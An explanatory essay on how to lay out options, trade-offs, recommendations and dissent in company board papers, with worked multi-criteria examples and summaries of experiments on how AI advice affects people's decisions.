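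A second survey, with 18 people, tested two changes. Everyone saw analyses laid out in clear steps, and in half of the analyses each step also came with two alternatives that the AI wrote and the researchers edited. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this when they saw only the clear steps, and four of nine did when they also saw the alternatives. In the first survey, five of ten had noticed it. The alternatives seem to have distracted people, but with groups this small, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

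On four of the eight tasks, people who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws, though those flaws weren't directly related to the alternatives. Perhaps having something to compare made them read more carefully. Virk and Liu call this early evidence. The study was also about checking analyses rather than choosing a strategy.

The alternatives were a poor fit for their readers. When the AI had used one statistical method to forecast sales, it offered two others and noted the strengths of each. A statistician could defend any of the three, but a marketing manager had no way to choose between them. She could have judged an alternative such as testing a price cut in one region before relying on a forecast. An AI that drafts options for a board should also offer choices that directors can assess using what they know about the business.

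An LLM may be more useful for suggesting objectives than for suggesting options. The students in Bond and colleagues' study recognised many objectives that they couldn't recall, and an LLM could give directors a list of objectives to tick. The directors should write their own lists first, so that the AI's list adds to their thinking rather than replacing it.

AI also makes sham options harder to spot. A preparer who wanted closure used to give leasing a thin paragraph, which directors could take as a warning. An LLM can now write four polished pages on leasing, with a timetable and a risk table, even if nobody has called any possible tenants. Directors can't use length or polish to judge whether someone has worked an option out. They can instead ask who looked into it, who that person spoke to, and where the rent figure came from.

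## How to show trade-offs

Once a paper contains real alternatives, the board has to compare them on several criteria, and usually no option is best on all of them. Suppose the manufacturer needs to replace the output of its ageing northern plant. It could build one large new plant elsewhere, refurbish the old one, or outsource the work to several suppliers. The directors care about financial return and resilience, which the preparer measures as the share of orders the company could still fill if its main production site shut down.

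### The consequence table

A consequence table lists the options against the criteria and gives each expected result in its own units.

| Option | Return over ten years | Orders still filled if the main site shuts |
|---|---|---|
| Build | £40 million | 40% |
| Refurbish | £28 million | 75% |
| Outsource | £10 million | 90% |

The preparer can first look for dominated options. A smaller new plant that returned £25 million and filled 70% of orders would be worse than refurbishment on both criteria, so the board could drop it. None of the three options here dominates another. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, warns against dropping options this way if the table leaves out cost, since the option worst on every benefit may also be the cheapest.

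Even without scoring, the table shows that the board has to decide whether more resilience is worth the return it would give up. Refurbishing instead of building gives up £12 million of return for 35 percentage points of resilience, or about £0.34 million a point. Outsourcing instead of refurbishing gives up another £18 million for 15 more points, or £1.2 million a point.

### Even swaps

In *Even swaps* (1998), John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa describe their method for settling arguments over trade-offs. The decision-maker changes an option on one criterion until it matches a rival, changes it on another criterion to compensate, and then ignores the first criterion, because the two options are now equal on it.

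The preparer asks how much of the new plant's £40 million return the directors would give up to raise its resilience from 40% to 75%. If they say £15 million, they value the new plant as much as an imaginary one that returns £25 million and fills 75% of orders. Refurbishment is then the better option, because it fills the same 75% and returns £28 million. If they would give up only £10 million, the imaginary plant returns £30 million, so building is better than refurbishing.

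Comparing options on more criteria takes more swaps. *Making Decisions*, a set of lecture slides (Hilton, 2022), goes through the article's example of a consultant choosing between five offices. He drops two as dominated, though one is $50 a month cheaper than the office that supposedly dominates it, so he must have decided that $50 didn't matter. He then treats five minutes of commuting as worth eight percentage points of access to his clients, and 250 square feet of space as worth $250 a month. After a few such swaps, the office with the highest rent dominates the rest.

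Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016), in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, found in an experiment that the order of the swaps systematically affected people's choices. They traced this to two biases that build up over successive swaps. People give extra weight to the criterion they are using as the measuring stick, and they weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

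Both biases would lead a director to name too small a sum when asked how much return she would give up for resilience. The preparer should therefore also ask how much extra return she would want to accept a fall in resilience from 75% to 40%. If she answers £8 million to the first question and £20 million to the second, she has no settled view on whether 35 points of resilience are worth £12 million, and the board should know that before it votes.

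### Scores and weights

Alternatively, the preparer can put all the criteria on one scale by giving the best option on each criterion 100, the worst 0, and the others scores in proportion. Refurbishment returns £28 million, which is 60% of the way from the worst return (£10 million) to the best (£40 million), so it scores 60 on return. It scores 70 on resilience by the same method.

Each option's total is then

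V = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

where each *v* is a score, each *w* is the weight on that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. With only two criteria, one weight is enough. If return gets *w*, resilience gets 1 − *w*.

| Option | Return score | Resilience score | Total at *w* = 0.3 | Total at *w* = 0.5 | Total at *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 0 | 30 | 50 | **70** |
| Refurbish | 60 | 70 | 67 | **65** | 63 |
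| Outsource | 0 | 100 | **70** | 50 | 30 |

Each option ranks first in one of the columns. Outsourcing leads when *w* is below 1/3, refurbishment from there to about 0.64, and building above that. A preparer who sets *w* to 0.7 and prints only the last column has therefore made the board's decision for it, even though the paper would look rigorous and every sum in it would be correct. An LLM asked to score and rank the options also has to weigh the criteria, even if no weight appears in its answer.

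The package should therefore give the points at which the ranking changes, ideally in terms that directors can judge. A weight of 0.5 means that the full £30 million range in return matters as much as the full 50-point range in resilience, so a point of resilience is worth £0.6 million. The two switching weights, 1/3 and 0.64, correspond to the £1.2 million and £0.34 million a point calculated directly from the consequence table. A director who thinks a point is worth about £0.5 million can see that she favours refurbishment, and that her valuation would have to change a good deal before another option ranked first.

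Totals are also easy to misread because they can be compared by difference but not by ratio. At *w* = 0.3, refurbishment scores 67 and building 30, but that doesn't make refurbishment twice as good, because zero only means the worst option on the list.

### Asking for weights

People often answer the question "How important is resilience?" without thinking about how much the options differ in resilience. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of buying a family car. If all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should hardly affect the choice, even though it sounds as if it deserves a large weight.

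A swing weight avoids this mistake because it measures the importance of moving from the worst to the best available level on a criterion. The preparer asks the directors to imagine an option that returns £10 million and fills 40% of orders, the worst figure in each column, and to choose which figure they would raise to its best level if they could raise only one. If they choose return, that swing gets 100, and they rate the swing in resilience against it. If they rate it at 50, *w* is 100/150, or 0.67, and building wins. At 60, *w* is 0.63 and refurbishment wins. Few directors could be sure whether they meant 50 or 60, which is another reason to show the switching points.

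Whoever fills in the consequence table shouldn't also set the weights. The Government Analysis Function separates subject experts, who judge how well each option performs, from the people whose preferences the analysis should represent. In a company, the preparer should fill in the table and the board should set the weights.

Scores need as much checking as weights. In the UK government's own worked example, raising the weight on one criterion from 50% to 60% and lowering two others moves option C from second place to first, narrowly ahead of option A. But C's score on another criterion is 40 in the table of agreed scores and 80 in the later tables, with no explanation. With the original 40, A would have come first under both sets of weights, which a reader who tested only the weights would miss.

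### When adding is valid

Adding scores across criteria requires that the trade-off between any two criteria not depend on the level of a third, a condition called mutual preferential independence. Suppose the board adds a third criterion, cash in the bank at the end of the first year. If directors would give up £12 million of return for 35 points of resilience when cash is plentiful, but not when it is short, the condition fails and no fixed set of weights can represent their preferences. According to the Government Analysis Function, the usual sign of this problem is that someone answers a question about preferences with "it depends". The preparer should then redefine the criteria rather than press for a number.

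The condition comes from the theory in Raiffa and Keeney's *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives* (1975). In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Smith, 2022), Dyer says the condition is enough, provided that any scores people define separately for each criterion measure strength of preference as well as order. For example, a score of 70 for refurbishment has to mean that going from 40% to 75% of orders is worth 70% as much as going from 40% to 90%.

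That may be false. Directors might care a great deal about filling three-quarters of orders and much less about the last 15 points. If they rate refurbishment's resilience at 85 instead of 70, refurbishment has the highest score from *w* = 0.20 to *w* = 0.68, a much wider range than before.

With only two criteria, the board has no third one to vary, so it should instead check that the rise in resilience from 40% to 75% matters as much to directors when return is low as when it is high. If a return of £10 million would breach the terms of a bank loan, directors may not care about resilience until the loan is safe, and adding the scores for return and resilience would mislead them.

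Adding weighted scores can also rule out a reasonable compromise. If refurbishment scored 45 on both criteria, neither rival would beat it on both, yet it could never come first, because the better of the other two totals at least 50 whatever the weights. A board that couldn't accept the worst level on either criterion could still reasonably choose refurbishment, but the formula can't represent that preference.

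### How the layout of the table affects the weights

A preparer can change the result by splitting a criterion into several, even without changing a score or suggesting a weight. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) split three objectives into three, four, five or six attributes and asked people to weight the objectives. People gave significantly more weight to objectives that were presented in more detail. This happened with several weighting methods, though the effect was somewhat weaker with those that inferred weights from judgments of whole options.

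In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), Jacobi and Hobbs developed one explanation, that people start by dividing the weight equally within each group of criteria and then adjust too little. In an extreme case they don't adjust at all, so with one column each for return and resilience, the two get equal weight and refurbishment wins. If the preparer splits resilience into fires, strikes and supplier failures, and each option scores the same on all three as it did on resilience, return's weight falls from half to a quarter and outsourcing wins. If the preparer splits return into three instead, building wins.

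Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that averages over large groups don't show what individuals do, and that averaging pulls weights toward equality. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that splitting a criterion can lower its weight as well as raise it. So a chair can't assume that splitting a criterion has raised the weight a particular director gives it. The objection is less reassuring for a board that averages its members' weights, because the average then determines the decision. A simple precaution is to ask first for the weight on resilience as a whole, and only then divide it among fires, strikes and supplier failures.

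A narrow range causes a similar problem. Suppose all three options could fill between 85% and 90% of orders. The worst would still score 0 and the best 100, so a 5-point difference would look as large as the original 50-point one. If a point of resilience is worth £0.6 million, the whole range would be worth £3 million, and the weight on resilience should fall from 0.5 to about 0.09. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires, under both of the methods tested. Swing questions direct attention to the range, but a preparer should still print the original units beside every score.

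### Stating uncertainty

The new plant's £40 million could be the average of two equally likely returns, £60 million if demand grows and £20 million if it doesn't. If refurbishment returns £28 million either way, building has an even chance of returning less. A score of 100 doesn't show this risk, and changing the weights won't reveal it. The Government Analysis Function points out that a standard analysis of this kind doesn't measure attitudes to risk, which would require asking the directors to choose between gambles and certain outcomes.

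The board can learn much of what it needs from a range with probabilities attached and a switching value. At *w* = 0.7, building beats refurbishment by 70 to 63, but a 10-point fall in its return score, equivalent to £3 million, would remove that lead. Building therefore wins only if the new plant returns more than £37 million, which is the switching value. A ten-year forecast can easily be wrong by more than £3 million.

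Probabilities should be given as numbers, because people interpret words such as "likely" very differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described a board of senior analysts that had agreed to report a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When he asked the members what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A company's directors could also easily approve a sentence without agreeing on what it means.

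Readers can misinterpret probability terms even when they have a glossary. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) studied how people read the terms in United Nations climate reports. Even with the definitions available, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the reports intended. Printing the numerical range next to each term helped. For preparers concerned that admitting uncertainty will make a paper less credible, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that numerical ranges reduced readers' trust only slightly, and less than verbal statements of uncertainty did. Both studies tested members of the public who had no decision to make.

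A paper, like a question to an LLM, can give both sides of a probability, such as "a 70% chance of opening on time and a 30% chance of opening late". It can also show the gains and losses of a trade-off together, for example by stating that refurbishment returns £12 million less than building and £18 million more than outsourcing. Both comparisons are true, but the first alone makes refurbishment look like a loss and the second alone makes it look like a gain.

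### Things that can't be scored

Many directors would object that the most important considerations don't belong in a table. The northern plant may be the largest employer in its town, and the company may have promised to stay. Giving that promise a score of 35 would seem absurd to them. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, note that the questions needed to produce such scores can distress people by making their judgments seem less coherent than they had thought, and may even lead them to reject the analysis.

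This is a good argument against combining everything into a single total, but not against showing trade-offs. The preparer can describe the promise in words next to the figures, as officials do in a Green Book summary table. Keeney, who did much to develop the scoring methods, accepts that most business decisions will never include a detailed analysis, but argues that clear objectives and alternatives still help people think through the pros and cons.

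The board can also use the figures to work out how much the unscored consideration has to matter to change the choice. At *w* = 0.7, building leads refurbishment by the equivalent of £3 million. Directors who choose refurbishment because of the town are judging that keeping the promise is worth at least that much to the company, but they don't have to put a total value on it. If building led by £30 million, they might still keep the promise, but they would know that doing so meant giving up the equivalent of £30 million.

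Companies can score more of their aims than directors may expect. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes how Keeney worked with members of Woodward-Clyde, a consulting firm, to express their preferences over its fundamental objectives using ten measures. This example doesn't show that the firm made better decisions afterwards.

Some considerations are limits rather than trade-offs. In an additive score, a high enough return can compensate for anything, including a serious safety risk. If directors think no return would justify a particular risk, they should set a minimum standard and remove any option that fails it before scoring begins.

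## Whether and when to show a recommendation

The preparer of a board paper on the trade-offs between building, refurbishing and outsourcing can recommend an option, leave the choice open, or hold the recommendation back until the directors have formed a view. The board's decision could depend on which of these the preparer does, even if the facts are the same.

### The best case for each practice

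Armed forces have a tradition of putting the recommendation first. Under the American military doctrine of completed staff work, a staff officer studies a problem, settles the details and brings the commander one finished solution to approve or reject. This saves the commander time and stops the officer from avoiding responsibility by handing over a list of options. The preparer may also know more about the problem than anyone else at the meeting, so leaving out their opinion would waste information. The argument about responsibility doesn't apply when an LLM writes "we recommend refurbishment", because an LLM has no career to risk, so a named person has to adopt the recommendation as their own.

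Leaving out the recommendation makes most sense when the choice depends on what the directors value. A preparer who recommends one of the manufacturer's three options has to weigh return against resilience for the board. Koon (2025) argues more generally in *A Beautiful Mind* that AI tools should help people reason but leave the conclusion to them. But even without a recommendation, a preparer's preference may still show in the order or length of the options, where directors can't question the reasons for it.

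A preparer can also give the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls the AI version of this "evaluative AI". Most AI decision aids provide recommendation-driven support, naming the option to choose with or without reasons. Miller proposes hypothesis-driven support, in which a director who leans toward refurbishment can ask for the evidence for and against it, then do the same for the other options. He thinks this fits how people decide, whereas a recommendation fixes their attention on one answer. He accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions made in large numbers. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that weighing the evidence takes more effort, so the method suits high-stakes decisions when there is time.

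Finally, the directors can record their own judgement before they see any advice. The advice then can't shape their first view, and the company gets the first estimates it needs to calculate the weight of advice.

### What judging first achieved

AI researchers often cite *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) as the origin of having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation, although the paper credits earlier studies with the idea. It treats this approach as a form of cognitive forcing, a medical term for checklists, pauses and other devices that make doctors think again before settling on a diagnosis.

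In one study, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw the suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three forcing designs. The three designs did not differ detectably, so the experiment is not evidence that recording a judgement works better than waiting half a minute.

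Forcing didn't improve overall performance either. Participants identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that forcing reduced correct answers from about 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, 27% of answers were correct even with forcing, compared with 49% among people who had no AI.

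Later tests gave mixed results, according to *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024). One found no significant difference in accuracy between people who judged first and people who saw the AI's answer first. In studies with radiologists, those who judged first used AI advice less, even when the AI was more accurate than they were. A director who has written down "close the plant" might similarly feel she has to defend it.

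Advice still influences people who make their own judgment first. In the Korean pension experiment, employees chose a portfolio before they saw the AI's, and most then revised their own. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes an experiment that would vary both this order and the warnings about accuracy, but it has no results yet.

### How much evidence people require

A recommendation can change which mistakes people make without changing how many. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) uses signal detection theory to detect this. The theory separates two causes of error. A person may be bad at telling good cases from bad ones, or may require too much or too little evidence before saying yes.

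Suppose a committee judges 200 investment proposals, of which 100 are good and 100 are bad. Its hit rate *H* is the share of good proposals it approves, and its false-alarm rate *F* is the share of bad ones it approves. Then

sensitivity: *d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

evidence threshold: *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*Z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity rises as the committee gets better at separating good proposals from bad. The threshold is positive if the committee is reluctant to say yes and negative if it says yes readily.

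| Committee | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Sensitivity | Threshold | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 16 | 1 | 0.5 | 134 |
| Neutral | 69 | 31 | 1 | 0 | 138 |
| Lenient | 84 | 50 | 1 | −0.5 | 134 |

The strict and lenient committees are equally accurate, but the lenient one approves about three times as many bad proposals. If approving a bad proposal costs £10 million and rejecting a good one costs £2 million, the strict committee's mistakes cost £260 million and the lenient committee's cost £532 million.

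Benk and Miller gave 290 people in the UK 20 word puzzles each. In each puzzle, participants saw 16 words, some deliberately misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. They received feedback on only the first ten puzzles. Benk and Miller randomly assigned people to work without AI or with one of four kinds of AI help. They generated the advice beforehand with GPT-4 and set its accuracy at 70%.

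| Help from the AI | Threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.19 lower |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | 0.34 lower |
| Recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations | 0.21 lower |
| Evidence to explore, with no recommendation (hypothesis-driven) | 0.09 lower, not significant |

The groups did not differ detectably in accuracy or sensitivity. People with hypothesis-driven support took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

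The explanations seem to have made it easier to say yes without making people any better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The exploration tool didn't undo the effect of a recommendation either. So if a preparer prints a recommendation and then adds a balanced list of pros and cons, the board may still ask for less evidence than it otherwise would. The effect also grew with use. Thresholds fell between the first ten puzzles and the last ten for people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, but Benk and Miller detected no such fall with hypothesis-driven support or without AI.

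They conclude that hypothesis-driven support keeps people's thresholds similar to those of people without AI, but failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the thresholds are the same. Compared with no AI, the 95% confidence interval for hypothesis-driven support runs from about 0.21 lower to 0.03 higher, so it could have lowered the threshold as much as a plain recommendation appeared to. Those two kinds of support differ by only 0.10, which could easily be chance (p is about 0.1 by a rough calculation). There is much stronger evidence that hypothesis-driven support does better than a recommendation with an explanation.

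Calling the shift a "hidden bias" also assumes that the original threshold was right. Without AI it was about 1.16, far stricter than the strict committee's. If half the puzzles contained the theme and both kinds of mistake mattered equally, the best threshold would be 0, so lowering it from 1.16 toward 0 would have been an improvement. With a sensitivity of 1, for instance, moving from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the share of themes people found from 25% to 37%, false alarms from 5% to 9%, and accuracy from 60% to 64%. The same shift could be expensive for a board considering acquisitions, because approving a bad one usually costs more than missing a good one.

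It is also unclear whether recommendations lower thresholds in general. Participants without AI rarely said yes. If the simulated AI recommended yes more often than that, participants who partly followed it would also say yes more often, and so appear to need less evidence. An AI that usually advised against acquisitions might make a board require more evidence.

Benk and Miller's claim that experts are just as susceptible is weaker still. Their experts were members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle. Those with more knowledge had higher sensitivity, but knowledge had no effect on the threshold. To show that knowledge gives no protection, the researchers would have to compare how far a recommendation moved the thresholds of more and less knowledgeable people, and preferably test people who make such decisions for a living.

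### Tests of evidence for and against

Le and colleagues built their version of hypothesis-driven support on the weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly one fact supports a conclusion:

weight of evidence = log [ P(fact if the conclusion is true) / P(fact if it is false) ]

Suppose 60% of past plant closures that went over budget involved a disputed lease, compared with 20% of those that stayed within budget. A disputed lease then has a weight of log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, in favour of "this closure will go over budget". A negative weight would count against that conclusion. The AI adds up the weights for each possible answer, which is valid only if the facts are independent. If it included both the disputed lease and the legal fees the dispute caused, it would count much of the same evidence twice.

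In the experiment, 302 members of the public judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Departed from the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
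| Its evidence only | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on every answer | 53% | 24% |

People who saw evidence on every answer took no longer than the others and had slightly better Brier scores (0.27, against 0.29 for those who saw a recommendation). Brier scores measure how far stated probabilities are from the truth, so lower is better. Showing people only the evidence for the AI's answer, while hiding the answer itself, made them reject the AI much more often when it was right. A preparer who deletes the recommendation from a paper written to defend it would produce a similar one-sided case for an unstated option.

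Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours any method that makes people follow the AI less. Showing evidence on every answer instead of a recommendation stopped people from accepting about 21 of every 100 wrong answers from the AI, but led to about 7 fewer right answers per 100 when the AI was right. If those rates stayed the same with a better AI, showing a recommendation would produce more right answers once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. The true break-even point is probably lower, because some people who rejected a wrong answer will have picked another wrong one.

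Like a recommendation, evidence can mislead people. In a smaller follow-up, the AI's evidence for one house clearly pointed to a medium price. Everyone who saw the evidence on all three possible answers chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from Miller's idea. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. The group testing this idea could click to see the evidence for and against.

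| Group | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Evaluative AI came last on Brier score, but the differences were not statistically significant, and with only four estimates per person the ranking could easily be due to chance. The extra time was statistically significant. Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence on both sides every time, so some of the group had little or no help.

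The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Kornowicz's AI was right about 15 of the 20 individuals he used, close to the break-even point calculated from Le's results, so neither method should have had a large advantage. The AI was also not much more accurate than the participants, so any kind of AI support could add little. Miller is an author of both experiments that favour his approach, which makes independent tests like Kornowicz's more valuable, though it doesn't make the favourable results wrong.

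### Pilots and investors

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) ran the test most like a real decision in *Beyond Recommendations*. In a flight simulator, 32 professional airline pilots chose where to land in three emergencies. Eight pilots saw recommended airports once the emergency began. Another eight saw no recommendations, but throughout the flight they saw coloured hints about problems at nearby airports. A third group had both, and a fourth had the same information without AI.

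In one emergency, Hamburg airport closed and the AI recommended nearby Hanover, without accounting for other Hamburg flights that would also divert there and fill it up. Six of the eight pilots who got recommendations chose Hanover without considering this traffic, compared with four of eight who got hints, three of eight who got both, and one of eight who had no AI.

Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was significant. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as six of eight versus four of eight about 30% of the time, so the study doesn't establish that hints are safer than recommendations. It shows that professionals can miss an important consideration when the AI leaves it out, as the marketing and sales staff did with the television maker's forecast.

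The hints also influenced pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports. Pilots without AI hardly mentioned these runways, but some who saw the red marks found the marks hard to ignore, even though they knew the runways were safe. A board paper that rates risks red, amber or green can steer directors in the same way, even if it makes no recommendation.

Recommendations didn't reliably lead to faster decisions than hints. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots given both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those given recommendations alone, though this was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Many of the pilots given both had already picked a suitable airport during normal flight, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm their plan.

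Seventeen of the pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Some pilots suggested seeing the AI's choice only after making their own. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet about a preferred airport until the first officer has spoken, because the first officer might otherwise just agree.

In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a more demanding way of having people form their own judgment before seeing the AI's input. The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, revised a portfolio of funds twice, once with an LLM recommending trades and once by writing down their own plan and reasons, after which the LLM commented on what they might have missed.

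Writing a plan took much longer, averaging 17.5 minutes for the round against 8.6. More people felt confident in their decisions after a recommendation (86% against 67%), and more said it gave them new insights (67% against 52%). But more people found comments on their own plan helpful (81% against 71%). Overall preferences were evenly split.

In their abstract, Reicherts and colleagues report "slightly better outcomes" for the comments, but the evidence is thin. Portfolios gained an average of 3.0 countries with comments and 2.3 with recommendations, a small difference given how much individuals varied. The balance between industries improved slightly more with recommendations. The researchers did no significance tests because they regarded the study as exploratory. The study is still useful to a board as a warning about the extra work, since a director would have to write out her reasoning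 for every agenda item.

### Routine approvals and irreversible choices

For a routine approval, such as renewing a supplier's contract, the board paper should open with a recommendation, the reasons for it and the strongest point against it. A company makes many decisions like this, so it can learn how often its recommendations are right, and it can usually correct a mistake at the next renewal. Doubling the time directors spend on each of these decisions would leave less time for more important ones. To check whether the board is starting to accept weaker cases, someone could occasionally reassess a few approved proposals without seeing the original recommendations.

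An irreversible choice, such as closing the northern plant, justifies more work. Directors should first read the options with the evidence for and against each, then privately write down which one they favour and what would change their minds. They should see the preparer's recommendation only after that. Never showing it would waste what the preparer knows, and the people in Le's experiment who saw no recommendation rejected more of the AI's right answers. None of these experiments tested this sequence on a board, so the case for it rests more on the harm a mistake could do than on proof that it works.

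The sequence fails if the first document reveals the recommendation. A title such as "Approval to close the northern plant" reveals it, and so does a summary that argues only for closure. The recommendation needs its own document, which directors open after they record their views. They also must not share the first document with any chatbot that might produce its own recommendation.

If the facts are settled and only the directors' values are in dispute, the preparer can make the recommendation conditional. For the three production options, it could read: "Refurbish if a point of resilience is worth between £0.34 million and £1.2 million to you. Build if it is worth less, and outsource if it is worth more." The directors get a clear answer without the preparer deciding for them how much resilience is worth.

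Some irreversible choices, such as whether to accept a settlement offer that expires on Friday, can't wait for all this. A board that expects such an offer can do what the pilots did during normal flight and agree in advance which terms it would accept. When the recommendation arrives, the directors can compare it with a view they already hold.

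## How to present dissent

Directors who have read a recommendation also need to know who disagrees with it and why. Suppose the finance director doubts the savings from closing the northern plant. The preparer could report her doubt in any of these forms.

| Form | What the directors read |
|---|---|
| Authentic dissent | "I expect savings of £4 million, not £6.5 million, because our largest customer may leave. I would vote no." (Finance director) |
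| Assigned dissent | "We asked a colleague to argue against closure. He notes that our largest customer may leave." |
| List of risks | "Loss of key customer. Likelihood: medium. Response: account manager to monitor." |
| Paraphrased minority view | "Some members of the executive team raised questions about the savings." |

Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view, so directors can question her and expect answers that go beyond the paper. In assigned dissent, a person or AI is told to argue the opposing side, which perhaps nobody in the room believes. A list of risks covers only how managers will cope with the closure once it goes ahead, so a director could read it all without learning that a senior colleague would vote no. The paraphrase omits the figure and the reason behind the objection, as well as who made it.

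### Four ways to produce objections

In devil's advocacy, the preparer presents a plan and someone else attacks its facts, assumptions and reasoning without having to propose anything better. The preparer then revises the plan, and the two repeat this until the remaining assumptions withstand criticism.

Dialectical inquiry requires a second complete plan. A second team lists the assumptions behind the proposal, reverses the important ones, and builds an opposing plan from the same data. If the closure plan assumes that the largest customer will accept deliveries from the southern plant, the second team assumes it won't, and works out how to keep the northern plant running for that customer. The teams debate both plans in front of the decision-makers, who decide which assumptions to keep and base the final plan on those. Cosier suggested that devil's advocacy might bring the same benefits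 without the work of specifying an alternative.

In a premortem, which takes less than an hour, the leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has gone ahead and failed badly. Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading one out until all the reasons are listed. The preparer then changes the plan to deal with the most serious ones. The psychologist Gary Klein, who devised the method, wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying reasons for it. That doesn't guarantee a better decision, but the exercise lets people criticise a plan without seeming disloyal.

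Multiple advocacy, which Alexander George proposed for American foreign policy in 1972, relies on people who already disagree. An official without a stake in the outcome, whom George called the custodian, first makes sure that each serious option has an advocate. The custodian then evens out differences in staff, information and access to the president, and sets aside enough time for debate. The president listens to the advocates and decides. On a company board, the chair could act as custodian by giving the finance director an analyst and as many pages as the closure team.

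### Assigned and authentic dissent compared

The standard experiment on structured debate is *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan. Small groups of MBA students worked on a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus (ordinary discussion until they agreed). Both kinds of debate led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to work together again, which could matter to a board that has to carry out its decision as a team.

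*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with middle managers who worked on strategic planning. Both debate methods again beat consensus. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people judging alone also made better judgments when exposed to a devil's advocate.

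Researchers have not agreed on which debate method is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups and reversed the 1986 result, finding that those using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, though they took longer. In the business game reported in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which involved students and experienced managers, dialectical inquiry performed best and left participants the most satisfied. Schweiger and Finger had already warned in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy* (1984) that the choice of task may have biased earlier comparisons. A board might therefore use dialectical inquiry when there is a real alternative to develop, and devil's advocacy when a second plan would only be padding.

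These experiments compared assigned dissent with little or no dissent, whereas Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared it with authentic dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award and learned that two others also preferred a low amount. A third person argued for a high amount, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases, since the researchers had written them in advance. Those who heard the devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view.

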